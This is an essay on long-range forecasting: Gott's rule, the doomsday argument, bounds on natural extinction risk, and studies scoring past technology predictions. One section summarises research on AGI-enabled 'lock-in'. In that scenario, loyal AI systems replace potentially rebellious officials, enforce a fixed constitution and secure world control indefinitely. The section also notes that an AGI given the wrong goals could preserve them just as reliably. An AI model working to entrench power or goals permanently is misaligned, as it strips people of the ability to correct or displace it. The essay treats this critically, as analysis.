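Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. For each of the six dogs over ten years old, he offered to bet Gott $1,000 that it would not live to twice its age, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. By his own rule, Gott could expect to win $3,000 overall. He declined. By 2008 all six dogs had died, and he would have lost every bet. Gott answers that the oldest dogs are special by definition and that the rule applies to a dog picked at random. He expected the rule to hold for at least 22 of the 24. Both men are right about the dogs, but humanity is more like one of the old dogs than one picked at random, because we know its age and something about what could kill it.

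Caves also worked out when the rule does hold for a thing of known age. Before you learn the age, the probability you assign to a total duration T must be proportional to 1/T². The chance of surviving to age t is then proportional to 1/t, so whatever has reached t has a chance of 1/(1 + Y) of reaching (1 + Y)t. Half of the things that reach any age must therefore double it, whether that age is a day or a million years. This is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows of no relevant time scale, but dogs, governments and baseball teams all have one.

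Gott agrees that records of similar cases give better forecasts where they exist, but says we have none for other intelligent species. Records do exist for mammals, whose species last two million years on average. Gott uses that figure to calculate a 95 percent range of 50,000 to 7.4 million more years for a typical mammal species, similar at the upper end to his range for humanity. This similarity supports the rough size of his estimate for natural dangers, but it doesn't account for the effects of technologies that no other mammal has built, such as nuclear weapons and spaceships.

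### The doomsday argument

The *doomsday argument* is based on the number of births instead of years. The physicist Brandon Carter thought of it around 1980, and the philosopher John Leslie first set it out clearly in print in 1989. The argument is unrelated to von Foerster's doomsday equation, which extrapolates a growth curve.

Leslie treats a person's place in the order of all human births as the number on a ball drawn from an urn. The urn holds either ten balls, numbered 1 to 10, or a million, numbered 1 to 1,000,000. If someone draws number 7, the urn almost certainly holds ten balls, because such a low number would be very unlikely in a draw from a million.

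Nick Bostrom works through an example in *The Doomsday Argument*. Suppose that either 200 billion or 200 trillion people will ever live, and that the evidence about wars, asteroids and so on gives the smaller total a probability of only 5 percent. You are roughly the 60 billionth person. If you count as a random draw from everyone who will ever live, your chance of having exactly that number is a thousand times higher with the smaller total. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of the smaller total becomes

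(0.05 × 1/200 billion) / (0.05 × 1/200 billion + 0.95 × 1/200 trillion) ≈ 98%.

Gott's rule forecasts how long something will last from its age alone. The Carter-Leslie argument requires an existing forecast and adjusts it, so someone who starts out optimistic can remain fairly optimistic. If the evidence had put the chance of the smaller total number of humans ever born at one in a million, the argument would raise it only to about one in a thousand.

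Counting births instead of years also makes the estimated end of humanity much sooner. Scientific American's *Can math predict the end of humanity?* uses 117 billion births so far and 132 million a year from now on, and gets a 50 percent chance that the last person will be born between 295 and 2,659 years from now. Gott's rule, applied to humanity's 200,000 years so far, gives a 50 percent range of about 67,000 to 600,000 more years. These figures are about 225 times larger, and the only difference in method is that Gott's rule treats the observer as random among years rather than among people.

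Under the doomsday argument, humanity could last much longer if birth rates were low. In *Doomsday Revisited*, Carter (2022) explains that he first assumed steady exponential growth, in which the people now alive are about as numerous as all who came before them. The argument then implied a drastic end within a few generations. Before publishing, he checked the population figures, found that they followed von Foerster's hyperbola and concluded that about 100 billion people had already lived. He now expects about 100 billion more. Those births would take less than 800 years at the present rate, but 100,000 years at a million a year. Carter also finds some reassurance in the argument, because if a world war killed everyone soon, we would be among the last tenth of all people, which would be unusual too.

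### Three objections

Critics ask why you should count as a random human rather than a random primate or thinking creature. Philosophers call the chosen group the *reference class*. In his *FAQ* on the argument, Bostrom points out that a narrow class could make "doomsday" harmless, since it might only mean that people will soon evolve into something more advanced. If the class also includes those descendants, the argument implies that there won't be many of them.

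The philosopher Andreas Mogensen replies in *Doomsday rings twice* that every inference from frequencies requires choosing a reference class, so this problem can't defeat the doomsday argument without defeating all the others. That is true, but an insurer can check whether smokers or people over sixty are the more useful class by seeing who dies, and nobody can run that check on the history of all thinking beings.

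Another complaint is that the reasoning ignores evidence. In Bostrom's example, a man with explosives in his truck who plans to blow up Stonehenge tonight would be foolish to predict its future from its age. This is a strong objection to Gott's rule, but Leslie can reply that his version starts from all the ordinary evidence and only then adjusts for birth order. That is a reasonable answer, but the final probability still depends on a prior that nobody knows how to set.

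The *self-indication assumption* removes the adjustment. According to this principle, your existence favours hypotheses with more people, in proportion to the number of people. In Bostrom's example, this multiplies the odds of the larger total by a thousand. Accounting for your birth number then divides them by a thousand, and the probability of the smaller total returns to 5 percent.

Bostrom replies with the story of a presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have two theories left, one with a trillion trillion observers in the universe and the other with a trillion times as many. When they plan a cheap experiment to decide between them, a philosopher tells them not to bother, because the second theory is already a trillion times as likely. Few people want to accept a principle that leads to this conclusion. Mogensen thinks the philosopher could cancel her conclusion by also taking into account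 where she finds herself, but he calls this defence only partly convincing. He still rejects the doomsday argument, because he thinks that knowing you are here now already gives you the relevant information about your birth number.

Philosophers disagree about which of these principles is right, and the choice can move the probability in the example from 98 percent back to 5 percent. The argument therefore gives a forecaster little reason to change a date.

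### 200,000 years of survival

Humanity's age gives firmer information about natural dangers. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, asked how high the natural risk could be without making our survival an implausible piece of luck. If the chance of extinction is a constant μ per year, the chance of surviving t years is

P = e^(−μt).

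A species facing a 1 in 14,000 risk of extinction each year would have only about one chance in a million of lasting 200,000 years, so the researchers rule out any higher rate. At 1 in 87,000 the chance is one in ten, which makes a higher rate unlikely. If we count the two million years of the genus *Homo* as our record, the rate that gives a one in ten chance of lasting that long is 1 in 870,000. The method covers natural dangers that nobody has thought of, because our ancestors survived those too.

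Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether survivorship bias distorts this calculation. Only species that survive can do it, so a long record of survival might be poor evidence about the risk. They used four models of how long a species takes to become capable of science. When that step happens by chance at a constant rate, the limits change by less than a factor of two, because in a very dangerous world the few species that got as far as science would have got there unusually fast and would have a short history.

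The record would be uninformative if science necessarily took almost 200,000 years to develop. The researchers find this implausible, partly because people in some parts of Africa made advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe. The fossil record is also consistent with their limits. Species related to ours typically lasted between 600,000 and a million years, and there have been only 18 mass extinctions in the past 541 million years.

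If the annual risk of natural extinction is at most 1 in 87,000, the risk before the year 10,000 is at most about 9 percent, and with a limit of 1 in 870,000 it is at most about 1 percent. These limits are reassuring over that span, but over a million years even the lower one adds up to 68 percent, so the method can't rule out natural extinction by then.

The limits hold only for dangers that have stayed the same or declined. People have lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years, and at the one-in-ten level the same calculation excludes only risks above about 1 in 35 a year. A risk that high would almost certainly destroy humanity within two centuries. A technology that nobody has built yet has no record, so the calculation sets no limit on its risk.

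Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suspect that the new risks are much larger than the natural ones. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused human extinction, the risk in 1962 was more than four times their highest limit for natural causes. The one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption, however. *Extinction of the human species* notes that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across very different environments and overcome people's ability to learn about the threat and respond.

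### Could AI make institutions permanent?

Past institutions have fallen because rulers died, successors changed their minds, officials rebelled or neighbours invaded. In the 2022 report *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove these causes. An institution run by AGI systems might then pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They call this *lock-in*, meaning that the institutions or values in control can no longer be displaced.

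Their argument begins with how an institution could preserve its goals. The founders of a state can leave a written constitution, but its readers will disagree about what it means. With AGI, the founders could store a complete digital mind that understands their intentions and can apply them to new cases. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes how this might work. The founders give an AGI the goal of enforcing their constitution and the power to do so, and they keep copies of the AGI in several places. Later systems will learn and change, so from time to time the institution reloads the original AGI to check that they still follow the constitution.

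Suppose an institution uses error correction to preserve a file of 10¹⁵ bits. It keeps 21 copies, and each bit in each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping in a year. Every year, the institution compares the copies and restores each bit to the majority value. An error survives only if at least 11 copies of the same bit flip in the same year, which has a probability of about 3.5 × 10⁻²⁸. Over a million years, the chance of even one wrong bit in the file is about one in three million. This calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, but a war, or a flaw in the software that compares them, could damage all of them at once.

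Finally, the institution must be secure against any challenger that might overthrow it. Loyal AI systems could replace the soldiers and officials who might otherwise rebel, and a government or alliance that controlled the whole world would have no foreign enemies. Keeping copies in many places would protect it against natural disasters. Only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action by other intelligent beings could then bring it down.

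The argument about storage is the strongest part, since computers already copy data almost perfectly. It is much less clear that a stored mind would keep an institution to its original goals. The stored mind might not understand a question that arises after thousands of years of new science. If its goals are closely tied to the rest of its thinking, learning what it needs could change them. The institution could forbid reasoning that might change its values, but new technology often raises philosophical questions, so a ban could also hold back the technology it needs for its defence.

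The founders would also have to know how to give an AGI the goals they want. If they failed, the system might preserve some other goals just as reliably. World control is another condition, and it is very hard to meet. It would become harder after people settled other stars, because an order sent at the speed of light would take 1,000 years to reach a colony 1,000 light years away, although copies of the system could travel with the settlers.

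An institution has an even chance of lasting until the year 10,000 only if its risk of failure averages no more than about 1 in 11,500 a year. For a million years, the figure is 1 in 1.4 million. No human institution has shown anything like this stability. That doesn't refute the argument for lock-in, which is about a new kind of institution, but it means the argument depends on engineering that nobody has tried.

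Lock-in would make the far future more predictable for anyone who knew what had been locked in. A forecaster in 2026 doesn't know whose values would be locked in or how much of the future they would determine. For example, a permanent world government might lock in only a ban on certain weapons, and knowing that it would last would then be little help in predicting the technology of the year 10,000.

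### Is this century unusually influential?

If AGI arrives within decades and makes lock-in possible, people alive now could shape everything that follows. Carl Sagan called the present era "the time of perils", because people can now destroy themselves but haven't yet settled other planets. Derek Parfit wrote that we live "during the hinge of history".

William MacAskill has argued against the claim that this is the most influential time of all. Humanity may have a very long future, and only one period can be the most influential, so before looking at the evidence we should think it very unlikely to be ours. If people exist for another million years, there are 10,000 centuries to come. MacAskill doubts that the arguments for our importance are strong enough to outweigh this low starting probability. He also expects later generations to know more about how to improve the future, as we know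 more than people did in 1600. If later people will have better opportunities, we might do more good by saving resources for them.

Toby Ord, who also worked on the extinction study, replied that we shouldn't treat every century as equally likely to be the decisive one. Humanity can go extinct or become permanently locked in only once, so the decisive century is more likely to come early than late. After 2,000 centuries without such an event, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for events that have not happened yet, gives a chance of 1 in 2,002 for the next century, however long the future may be. Spreading the probability evenly over a billion years gives about 1 in 10 million.

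Ordinary evidence can also justify believing something very improbable. A lottery ticket has one chance in millions of winning, but a newspaper report of the winning number is enough to convince the owner that it won. The evidence about this century is much harder to check than a lottery result, so MacAskill's caution is reasonable, but some of that evidence doesn't depend on speculation about AI. Karnofsky's calculation that present growth can't continue for another 82 centuries implies that our time is unusual, although a period of fast growth isn't necessarily an influential one.

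In 1997 Gott had made a similar point to MacAskill's, against people who expected computers or genetic engineering to secure humanity's future. He asked why, if a discovery made now led to a billion years of intelligent life, we are not among the many who would live after it. Mogensen uses the low starting odds to make a second doomsday argument. Suppose 10 billion people live through the time of perils and are more important than anyone who comes later. They would be a tenth of all people if only 100 billion ever live, but one in 10,000 if 100 trillion do. Finding yourself among them therefore multiplies the odds of an early end by a thousand, which again raises a 5 percent chance of extinction to 98 percent.

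Mogensen suggests that we can avoid this conclusion by doubting that we can do much to affect the long-run future. We would then be living through a decisive period without being especially important ourselves. His argument also depends on the assumption that you are a random draw from all people, so anyone who rejects that assumption has no reason to accept the 98 percent figure.

The debate is partly about the word "most". If there are 10,000 centuries to come and each is equally likely to be the most influential, ours has about a 0.01 percent chance of being the most influential and a 1 percent chance of being among the top hundred. A century in that group would still matter enormously. Whether ours belongs there depends largely on whether the engineering behind lock-in works and whether somebody gains the power to use it, and we can't settle either question by counting centuries.

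## How accurate long-range forecasts have been

In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, listed one hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely before 2000. Most predictions about technology are never checked, but this list is a fair test of forecasting 33 years ahead because it is long, covers many fields and has a single deadline.

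### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reported that fewer than half of a hundred forecast innovations arrived in time. He asked eight experts from industry and universities to rate each forecast independently on a five-point scale, which Muehlhauser (2016) describes in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*. A rating of 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 3 meant "not yet", and 5 meant "What were they thinking?" A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better, and about 45 of the hundred were.

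The judges gave their best ratings to forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to people's homes. They gave their worst to forecasts of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. About 80 percent of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, compared with fewer than half in the other fields. According to Albright, this is because computers and communications equipment were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend, while human hibernation had no such trend.

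In *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), the economist John Kay drew a similar lesson from the list. Anyone in 1966 who had projected the recent pace of change in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more than people got. They would have expected too little only in electronics.

Kahn and Wiener were also much too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates. Muehlhauser considered a milder reading, in which they gave each innovation perhaps a 65 to 90 percent chance. But they gave chances of up to five in six to innovations on a second list of 25 "less likely" ones, so they must have thought those on the main list more likely still and should have expected at least 83 successes. Even untrained people are less overconfident in quizzes, where they are typically right 70 to 80 percent of the time when they say they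 are 90 percent sure.

### Scores of 76 and 14 percent

Forecasters of military technology seem to have done much better. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from five sources, including a thriller, published between 1991 and 2000. Ten senior US Army scientists each scored the forecasts in the fields they knew from 0 to 1. A technology counted as available if anyone in any country had built and tested a complete system, offered it for sale or put it into use, even experimentally.

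The average score was 0.76. As with Kahn and Wiener's list, information technology was easier to forecast. The 38 forecasts about sensors, command systems and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, and the 43 about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65.

In the same article, Kott and Perconti cite a 2013 study by S. R. Fye and colleagues, in which 38 to 39 percent of technology forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 percent of those looking further did. Much of the difference between this 14 percent and Kott and Perconti's 76 percent could come from the scoring rules. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted year. If a forecast made in 1995 predicted a weapon for 2020, the horizon would be 25 years and the margin seven and a half years. If the weapon appeared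 in 2005, the forecast would fail this test because the weapon came too early, but Kott and Perconti would give it full marks.

The stricter rule suits published timelines better because they give dates, but it allows large errors in forecasts of the distant future. A forecast made today for the year 10,000 would count as correct if the event happened between about 7600 and 12,400.

Kott and Perconti also cite a small study by Parente and Anderson-Parente. In 1981, forecasters sorted 18 possible developments in mental health care into nine that would happen within 30 years and nine that would not, and 13 of the 18 predictions (72 percent) proved correct. Guessing by coin toss would get at least 13 right about one time in 20.

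None of these scores measures how much the forecasters failed to predict. Kott and Perconti consider this perhaps the most serious weakness of their study, because an army can prepare for every predicted weapon and still lose to an unexpected one.

Older predictions did no better than Kahn and Wiener's. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions by Americans with what had happened since, and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Experts were no more accurate about their own field than other people were. Predictions about the effects of a technology were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, which is a reason to doubt forecasts of the singularity, since they are mostly about effects.

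### Kurzweil's own score and other people's

Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes the world of 2009 and 2019 in detail. In 2010, he reviewed 147 of his predictions for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. By his count, 86 percent were right or nearly right.

Stuart Armstrong organised an independent assessment. He divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements, which nine volunteers from the internet rated on a scale from true to false. They found the statements about evenly split between right and wrong. In 2020, Armstrong repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers and 105 statements about 2019. This time more than half of the ratings were "false", the lowest on the scale.

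Kurzweil's score is higher mainly because he interpreted his predictions generously. He had written that by 2009 people would commonly have computers embedded in their clothing and jewellery, and he defended this by pointing to phones carried in pockets and music players worn as pins. A reader who had expected computers in the cloth itself would call the prediction false. He also rated predictions "essentially correct" if he expected them to come true a year or two late. Armstrong's volunteers had no reputation at stake. They were probably not hostile to Kurzweil either, since they came largely from an online community that takes forecasts about AI seriously.

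The decline from 2009 to 2019 is more informative than either score alone, because Armstrong assessed predictions from the same book on a similar scale. For 2019, Kurzweil predicted that people would routinely use virtual reality through glasses and contact lenses, and that nearly all roads would have reliable systems for automated driving. He also predicted that people would begin to form relationships with automated personalities. Many judges would have called that premature in 2019, but within a few years millions of people were using chatbots as companions. Some of his failures were therefore errors of timing, which matter a great deal to anyone who relies on his date of 2045.

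### Dates for thinking machines

Most predicted dates for human-level AI have not arrived, so researchers have looked for patterns in the predictions instead of checking their accuracy. In 2012, Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published a study of 95 such predictions, going back to the 1950s. More than a third placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction, regardless of when it was made. Such a date is convenient for a forecaster because it is close enough to be exciting but too far off to be checked soon. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predicted dates were indistinguishable from non-experts'. Katja Grace of AI Impacts later traced that finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

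The long-range forecasts whose dates have passed were too early. The American AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that machines would, within twenty years, be able to do any work a man can do. I. J. Good's guess was 1978. *AI 2027* included predictions for 2025 and so needed a self-assessment within a year, but few other AI forecasts are as easy to check.

Sceptics have made equally bad mistakes in the other direction. In October 1903, the *New York Times* suggested that a working flying machine might take between one and ten million years, and the Wright brothers flew 69 days later. The physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed power from the atom as "moonshine" in 1933, and Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor nine years later. In 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut said it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at the board game Go, and a computer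 did so nineteen years later.

People remember these cases because the mistakes were so large, so these cases don't show how often sceptics are wrong. They do show that "not for centuries" is also a forecast, and needs evidence as much as "within twenty years" does. Rutherford understood atomic nuclei as well as anyone alive, but he couldn't allow for the splitting of uranium by neutrons, which nobody had discovered yet.

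### Predictions for 2022 to 2026

Some newer forecasts have now come due. Peter Diamandis, the American founder of the X Prize competitions, published a list that runs to 2038. According to the list, between 2022 and 2026 robots that can read lips and gestures would become common in middle-income homes, private companies would launch people to Mars, electric vehicles would make up half of new sales, and power companies would sign contracts for solar electricity at one cent per kilowatt-hour. By 2026, car ownership would have ended, self-driving cars would dominate the roads, and 100,000 people would be commuting by air taxi in each of several large cities.

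Only the solar forecast came true, and it did so early. Developers in Saudi Arabia agreed to a price of 1.04 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2021. Electric cars made up about a fifth of new car sales by 2024. Self-driving taxis operate in some cities, but people still own cars. The car forecasts failed partly because people keep their cars for a long time. The average car in the United States is more than twelve years old, so even if every new car sold since 2018 had been able to drive itself, older cars would still make up much of the traffic.

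In 2014, Elon University and the Pew Research Center asked nearly 1,900 experts whether automation would destroy more jobs than it created by 2025. Forty-eight percent said it would and 52 percent said it wouldn't. Unemployment in the United States was a little over 4 percent in 2025, so the majority appears to have been right. But opinion was so evenly divided that the survey was of little use as a forecast.

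### Why the record is hard to read

The next table compares the scores.

| Forecasts | Years ahead | What counted as a success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations (Albright) | 33 | Average rating of 2 or better from eight judges | 45% |
| 81 military technologies (Kott and Perconti) | 20–29 | A working system anywhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |
| Technology forecasts (Fye and colleagues) | 11 or more | Event close to the predicted year | 14% |
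| 18 developments in mental health care (Parente and Anderson-Parente) | 30 | Happened, or didn't, as predicted | 72% |
| Kurzweil on 2009, his own score | 10 | Entirely or essentially correct | 86% |
| Kurzweil on 2009, volunteers | 10 | Rated true or weakly true | About half |
| Kurzweil on 2019, volunteers | 20 | Rated true or weakly true | Less than half |
| American predictions, 1890–1940 (Wise) | Up to 86 | Fulfilled or in the process of fulfilment | Less than half |

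The studies' accuracy rates range from 14 to 86 percent, with no clear relation to how far in advance the forecasts were made. Each study used different forecasts and a different scoring rule, which hides any effect of how far ahead the forecasts were.

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser examines how far his employer, Open Philanthropy, could rely on forecasts of ten years or more. He concludes that it is hard to learn much of value from the record of past forecasts. Many old forecasts are too vague to check. In 1964, forecasters predicted that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but didn't specify how often a forecast had to be right to count as reliable. They also predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. A judge who already admires the forecaster can usually interpret such predictions in a way that makes them true.

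Precise forecasts can be hard to grade too. A 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual level was about 370, so the forecast was only 3 percent too high. But the level was already about 327 in 1972, so the forecast overestimated the rise by about a quarter.

Forecasters also rarely state how confident they are, which makes their calibration hard to judge. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they gave each an even chance, but very overconfident if they were 90 percent sure. Forecasts usually aren't compared with a simple method either, so nobody can tell whether the questions were hard. In 1980, forecasters predicted a world population of 6.35 billion in 2000, which was only 3 or 4 percent too high, but extending the existing trend might have been just as accurate. Organisers also seldom planned to check the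 results, so forecasters had little reason to be careful.

People who compile lists of forecasts can unintentionally bias them toward successes, because predictions usually become famous by coming true. Holden Karnofsky tried to avoid this when he had a small consultancy, Arb Research, score predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He explains on his blog, Cold Takes, that they had made predictions about technologies somewhat like AI, had probably thought about them reasonably carefully, and were clearly not famous just for having been right.

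*Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022) assessed predictions only from the nonfiction of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, and concluded that the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Asimov and Clarke did much better than Heinlein. Karnofsky considered this record fine, and pointed out that today's AI forecasters put far more work into their forecasts than the three writers had.

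The programmer Dan Luu replied that the scoring was too generous. He graded a group of well-known futurists and found that several were right no more than about one time in ten, including Kurzweil at about 7 percent. The people with good records in his survey tended to know one industry in depth, while those with poor records relied on sweeping trends or expected a single technology to solve everything.

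Two honest judges can differ this much over the same text. If two of a prediction's four claims come true, one judge might fail the whole prediction while the other awards two points out of four. A book of such predictions would score 0 percent by the first method and 50 percent by the second. Luu's evidence weakens Karnofsky's conclusion because the score depends so much on the judge, but Luu's own low figures are uncertain for the same reason.

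### Twenty-five years of political change

The best way to find out how accuracy declines as forecasts look further ahead is to ask the same people the same questions over several time horizons. The psychologist Philip Tetlock did this in 1988 and 1997, as part of a larger study of political experts. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results, and was published after the last 25-year forecasts came due in 2022.

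Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They gave the probability that each of about twenty countries and groups would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered forty questions about changes to national borders. Tetlock and colleagues scored the forecasts by the squared error of their probabilities, as forecasting tournaments do. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25.

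Specialists in nuclear proliferation scored 0.02 on the five-year questions and 0.05 on the 25-year questions. Someone who knew that 12 percent of the answers to the 25-year questions would be yes, and said 12 percent every time, would have scored about 0.10. So the specialists could tell the likely countries from the unlikely ones, and they did better than the other participants. On borders, specialists did no better than anyone else. The average penalty over 25 years was about 0.15, compared with about 0.17 for always stating the true frequency of change, and error grew two and a half times as fast as it did for nuclear weapons.

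According to a follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, the nuclear specialists' lead over the generalists grew the further ahead they forecast. When a country that went nuclear within 25 years was paired at random with one that didn't, the specialists had given the first a higher probability 97 percent of the time, and the generalists 89 percent. These results are impressive, but only three countries changed status (India, Pakistan and North Korea), and a reader of a good newspaper in 1997 could have ruled out many of the others. Tetlock and colleagues had chosen subjects that change slowly to give the forecasters some chance of being right.

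They also extended the error curves beyond the data. By this projection, a little after 50 years, forecasts about borders become no better than always saying 50 percent. Specialists' forecasts about nuclear weapons are still better than that after a century. These projections are based on three forecast horizons and assume that the pattern continues.

In 1997, the specialists gave an 11 percent chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, and the other forecasters gave 18 percent. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if there had been a nuclear war. Because we see only one outcome, a good record on rare disasters may reflect luck as much as judgment.

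### A random walk for prices

Prices of technologies offer far more data. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors should be when a forecaster simply extends a price trend. They treat the price as a random walk with drift. Let y be the natural logarithm of the price. Each year

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ,

where μ is the average yearly change, or drift, and nₜ is a random shock with standard deviation K. The shocks accumulate, because next year's change starts from wherever the price is now. A forecaster who has observed m yearly changes estimates μ from them and predicts the price τ years ahead. The variance of the error is then

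K²(τ + τ²/m).

The first term comes from the shocks that accumulate over the forecast period. The second comes from error in the estimated drift, which has a larger effect the further ahead the forecast extends. The two terms are equal when τ equals m, that is, when the forecast extends as far ahead as the data go back.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. For each one they pretended to be at some date in the past, used only the preceding six years of prices, and forecast up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts. Errors grew with distance in the way the formula predicts, but they were larger overall, because a good or bad year tends to carry over into the next. With a correction for this, and 33 yearly changes to learn from, the standard deviation of the error becomes

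s = K√(1.87(τ + τ²/m) − 0.90).

Solar panels are the main example. The forecast starts from the 2013 price of $0.82 per watt and uses μ = −0.10, K = 0.15 and m = 33. The table gives the forecast price 10 and 50 years later, with a range of two standard deviations either way.

| Years ahead | Median price per watt | s | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.30 | 0.73 | $0.07 to $1.29 |
| 50 | $0.0055 | 2.30 | $0.00006 to $0.55 |

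The top of the forecast range is 18 times the bottom after ten years and almost 10,000 times the bottom after fifty. The ten-year forecast did well, since the actual price in 2023 was below the median but within the range. The fifty-year range runs from modest progress to panels that cost practically nothing, but it is still more useful than a single number.

The test has some weaknesses. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and left out 13 that had not clearly become cheaper, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster at the beginning of the period could not have known which ones to leave out. The results changed little when they extended the horizon to 73 years, but only one of their price series, for milk in the United States, is long enough to test forecasts more than 34 years ahead.

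### The same formula after 8,000 years

For solar panels 8,000 years ahead, the formula gives a median price of about 10⁻³⁴⁷ dollars per watt, with a range of a factor of 10²⁴⁹ either way. Even that range is too narrow, because at its highest price one dollar would buy more than 10⁹⁸ watts of solar panels, while all the stars in the visible universe emit only about 2 × 10⁴⁹ watts.

The formula fails because it assumes that the drift never changes. It allows for error in estimating the drift, but not for a trend that ends when panels approach the cost of their materials, when people switch to something else or when nobody makes them any more. Farmer and Lafond note that even Moore's law may be a good approximation only over 50 years or less. Changes of trend were rare and small enough over twenty years that the formula still worked, but they would determine the outcome over 8,000 years.

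A longer record would reduce only the error from estimating the drift. A forecaster would need 8,000 years of prices to make that error no larger than the error from accumulated shocks, and the technology would have to remain the same kind of thing, measured in the same unit, throughout.

### Knowledge that nobody has yet

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that some of the future can't be forecast by any method. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, from 1957, he reasons as follows:

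1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. If people today could work out what scientists will discover in 2100, they would have made the discovery today, and it would no longer be future knowledge. Popper claimed that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can work out its own future results in advance. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later illustrated the point with someone in the Stone Age who predicts the invention of the wheel. To explain what a wheel is, he has to describe a hub, a rim and spokes, and in doing so he invents it.

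This argument explains some of the forecasting record. Rutherford could not have allowed for nuclear fission in 1933 without discovering it. The argument also explains why timelines to the year 10,000 are full of ideas people already have, such as antimatter engines and shells around the Sun. These timelines can't include inventions that depend on physics or biology unknown in 2026.

The argument still allows some kinds of prediction. Popper accepted conditional predictions, such as an economist's forecast of what will happen to prices if supply falls. People can also predict that a quantity will improve without knowing how. In 1975, Gordon Moore predicted how many transistors the chips of 1985 would have without knowing their designs. Kahn and Wiener did best on computing for the same reason. People can also predict that engineers will build something whose principles are already known,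 and physical limits apply even to future discoveries, provided that the known laws are correct. Popper's argument does rule out describing the new ideas themselves, which would matter most over thousands of years.

### A hundred years at most

Writers disagree on how far ahead a forecast must look to count as long-range. EA Forum's *Long-range forecasting* notes that some definitions begin at ten years, while *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, a comment on Tetlock's results, calls ten-year forecasts medium-term.

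The longest test of a large set of technology forecasts with a common due date is Albright's, which spanned 33 years. Wise's oldest predictions were 86 years old when he published, though he also counted some that were still being fulfilled. Von Foerster's equation came due after 66 years, but it forecast population, not technology.

A few individual forecasts have held up over longer periods. In December 1900, the *Ladies' Home Journal* printed predictions by John Elfreth Watkins for the year 2000. He expected wireless telephones, photographs sent over any distance and ready-cooked meals, but he also expected the letters C, X and Q to drop out of the alphabet and mosquitoes to disappear. Journalists have often reviewed the list, usually because its successes are so striking, so it is a single example and not a representative one.

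No one has checked a dated technology forecast over more than a hundred years, and the checks over that span were informal. The year 10,000 is about 8,000 years away, or eighty times as long.
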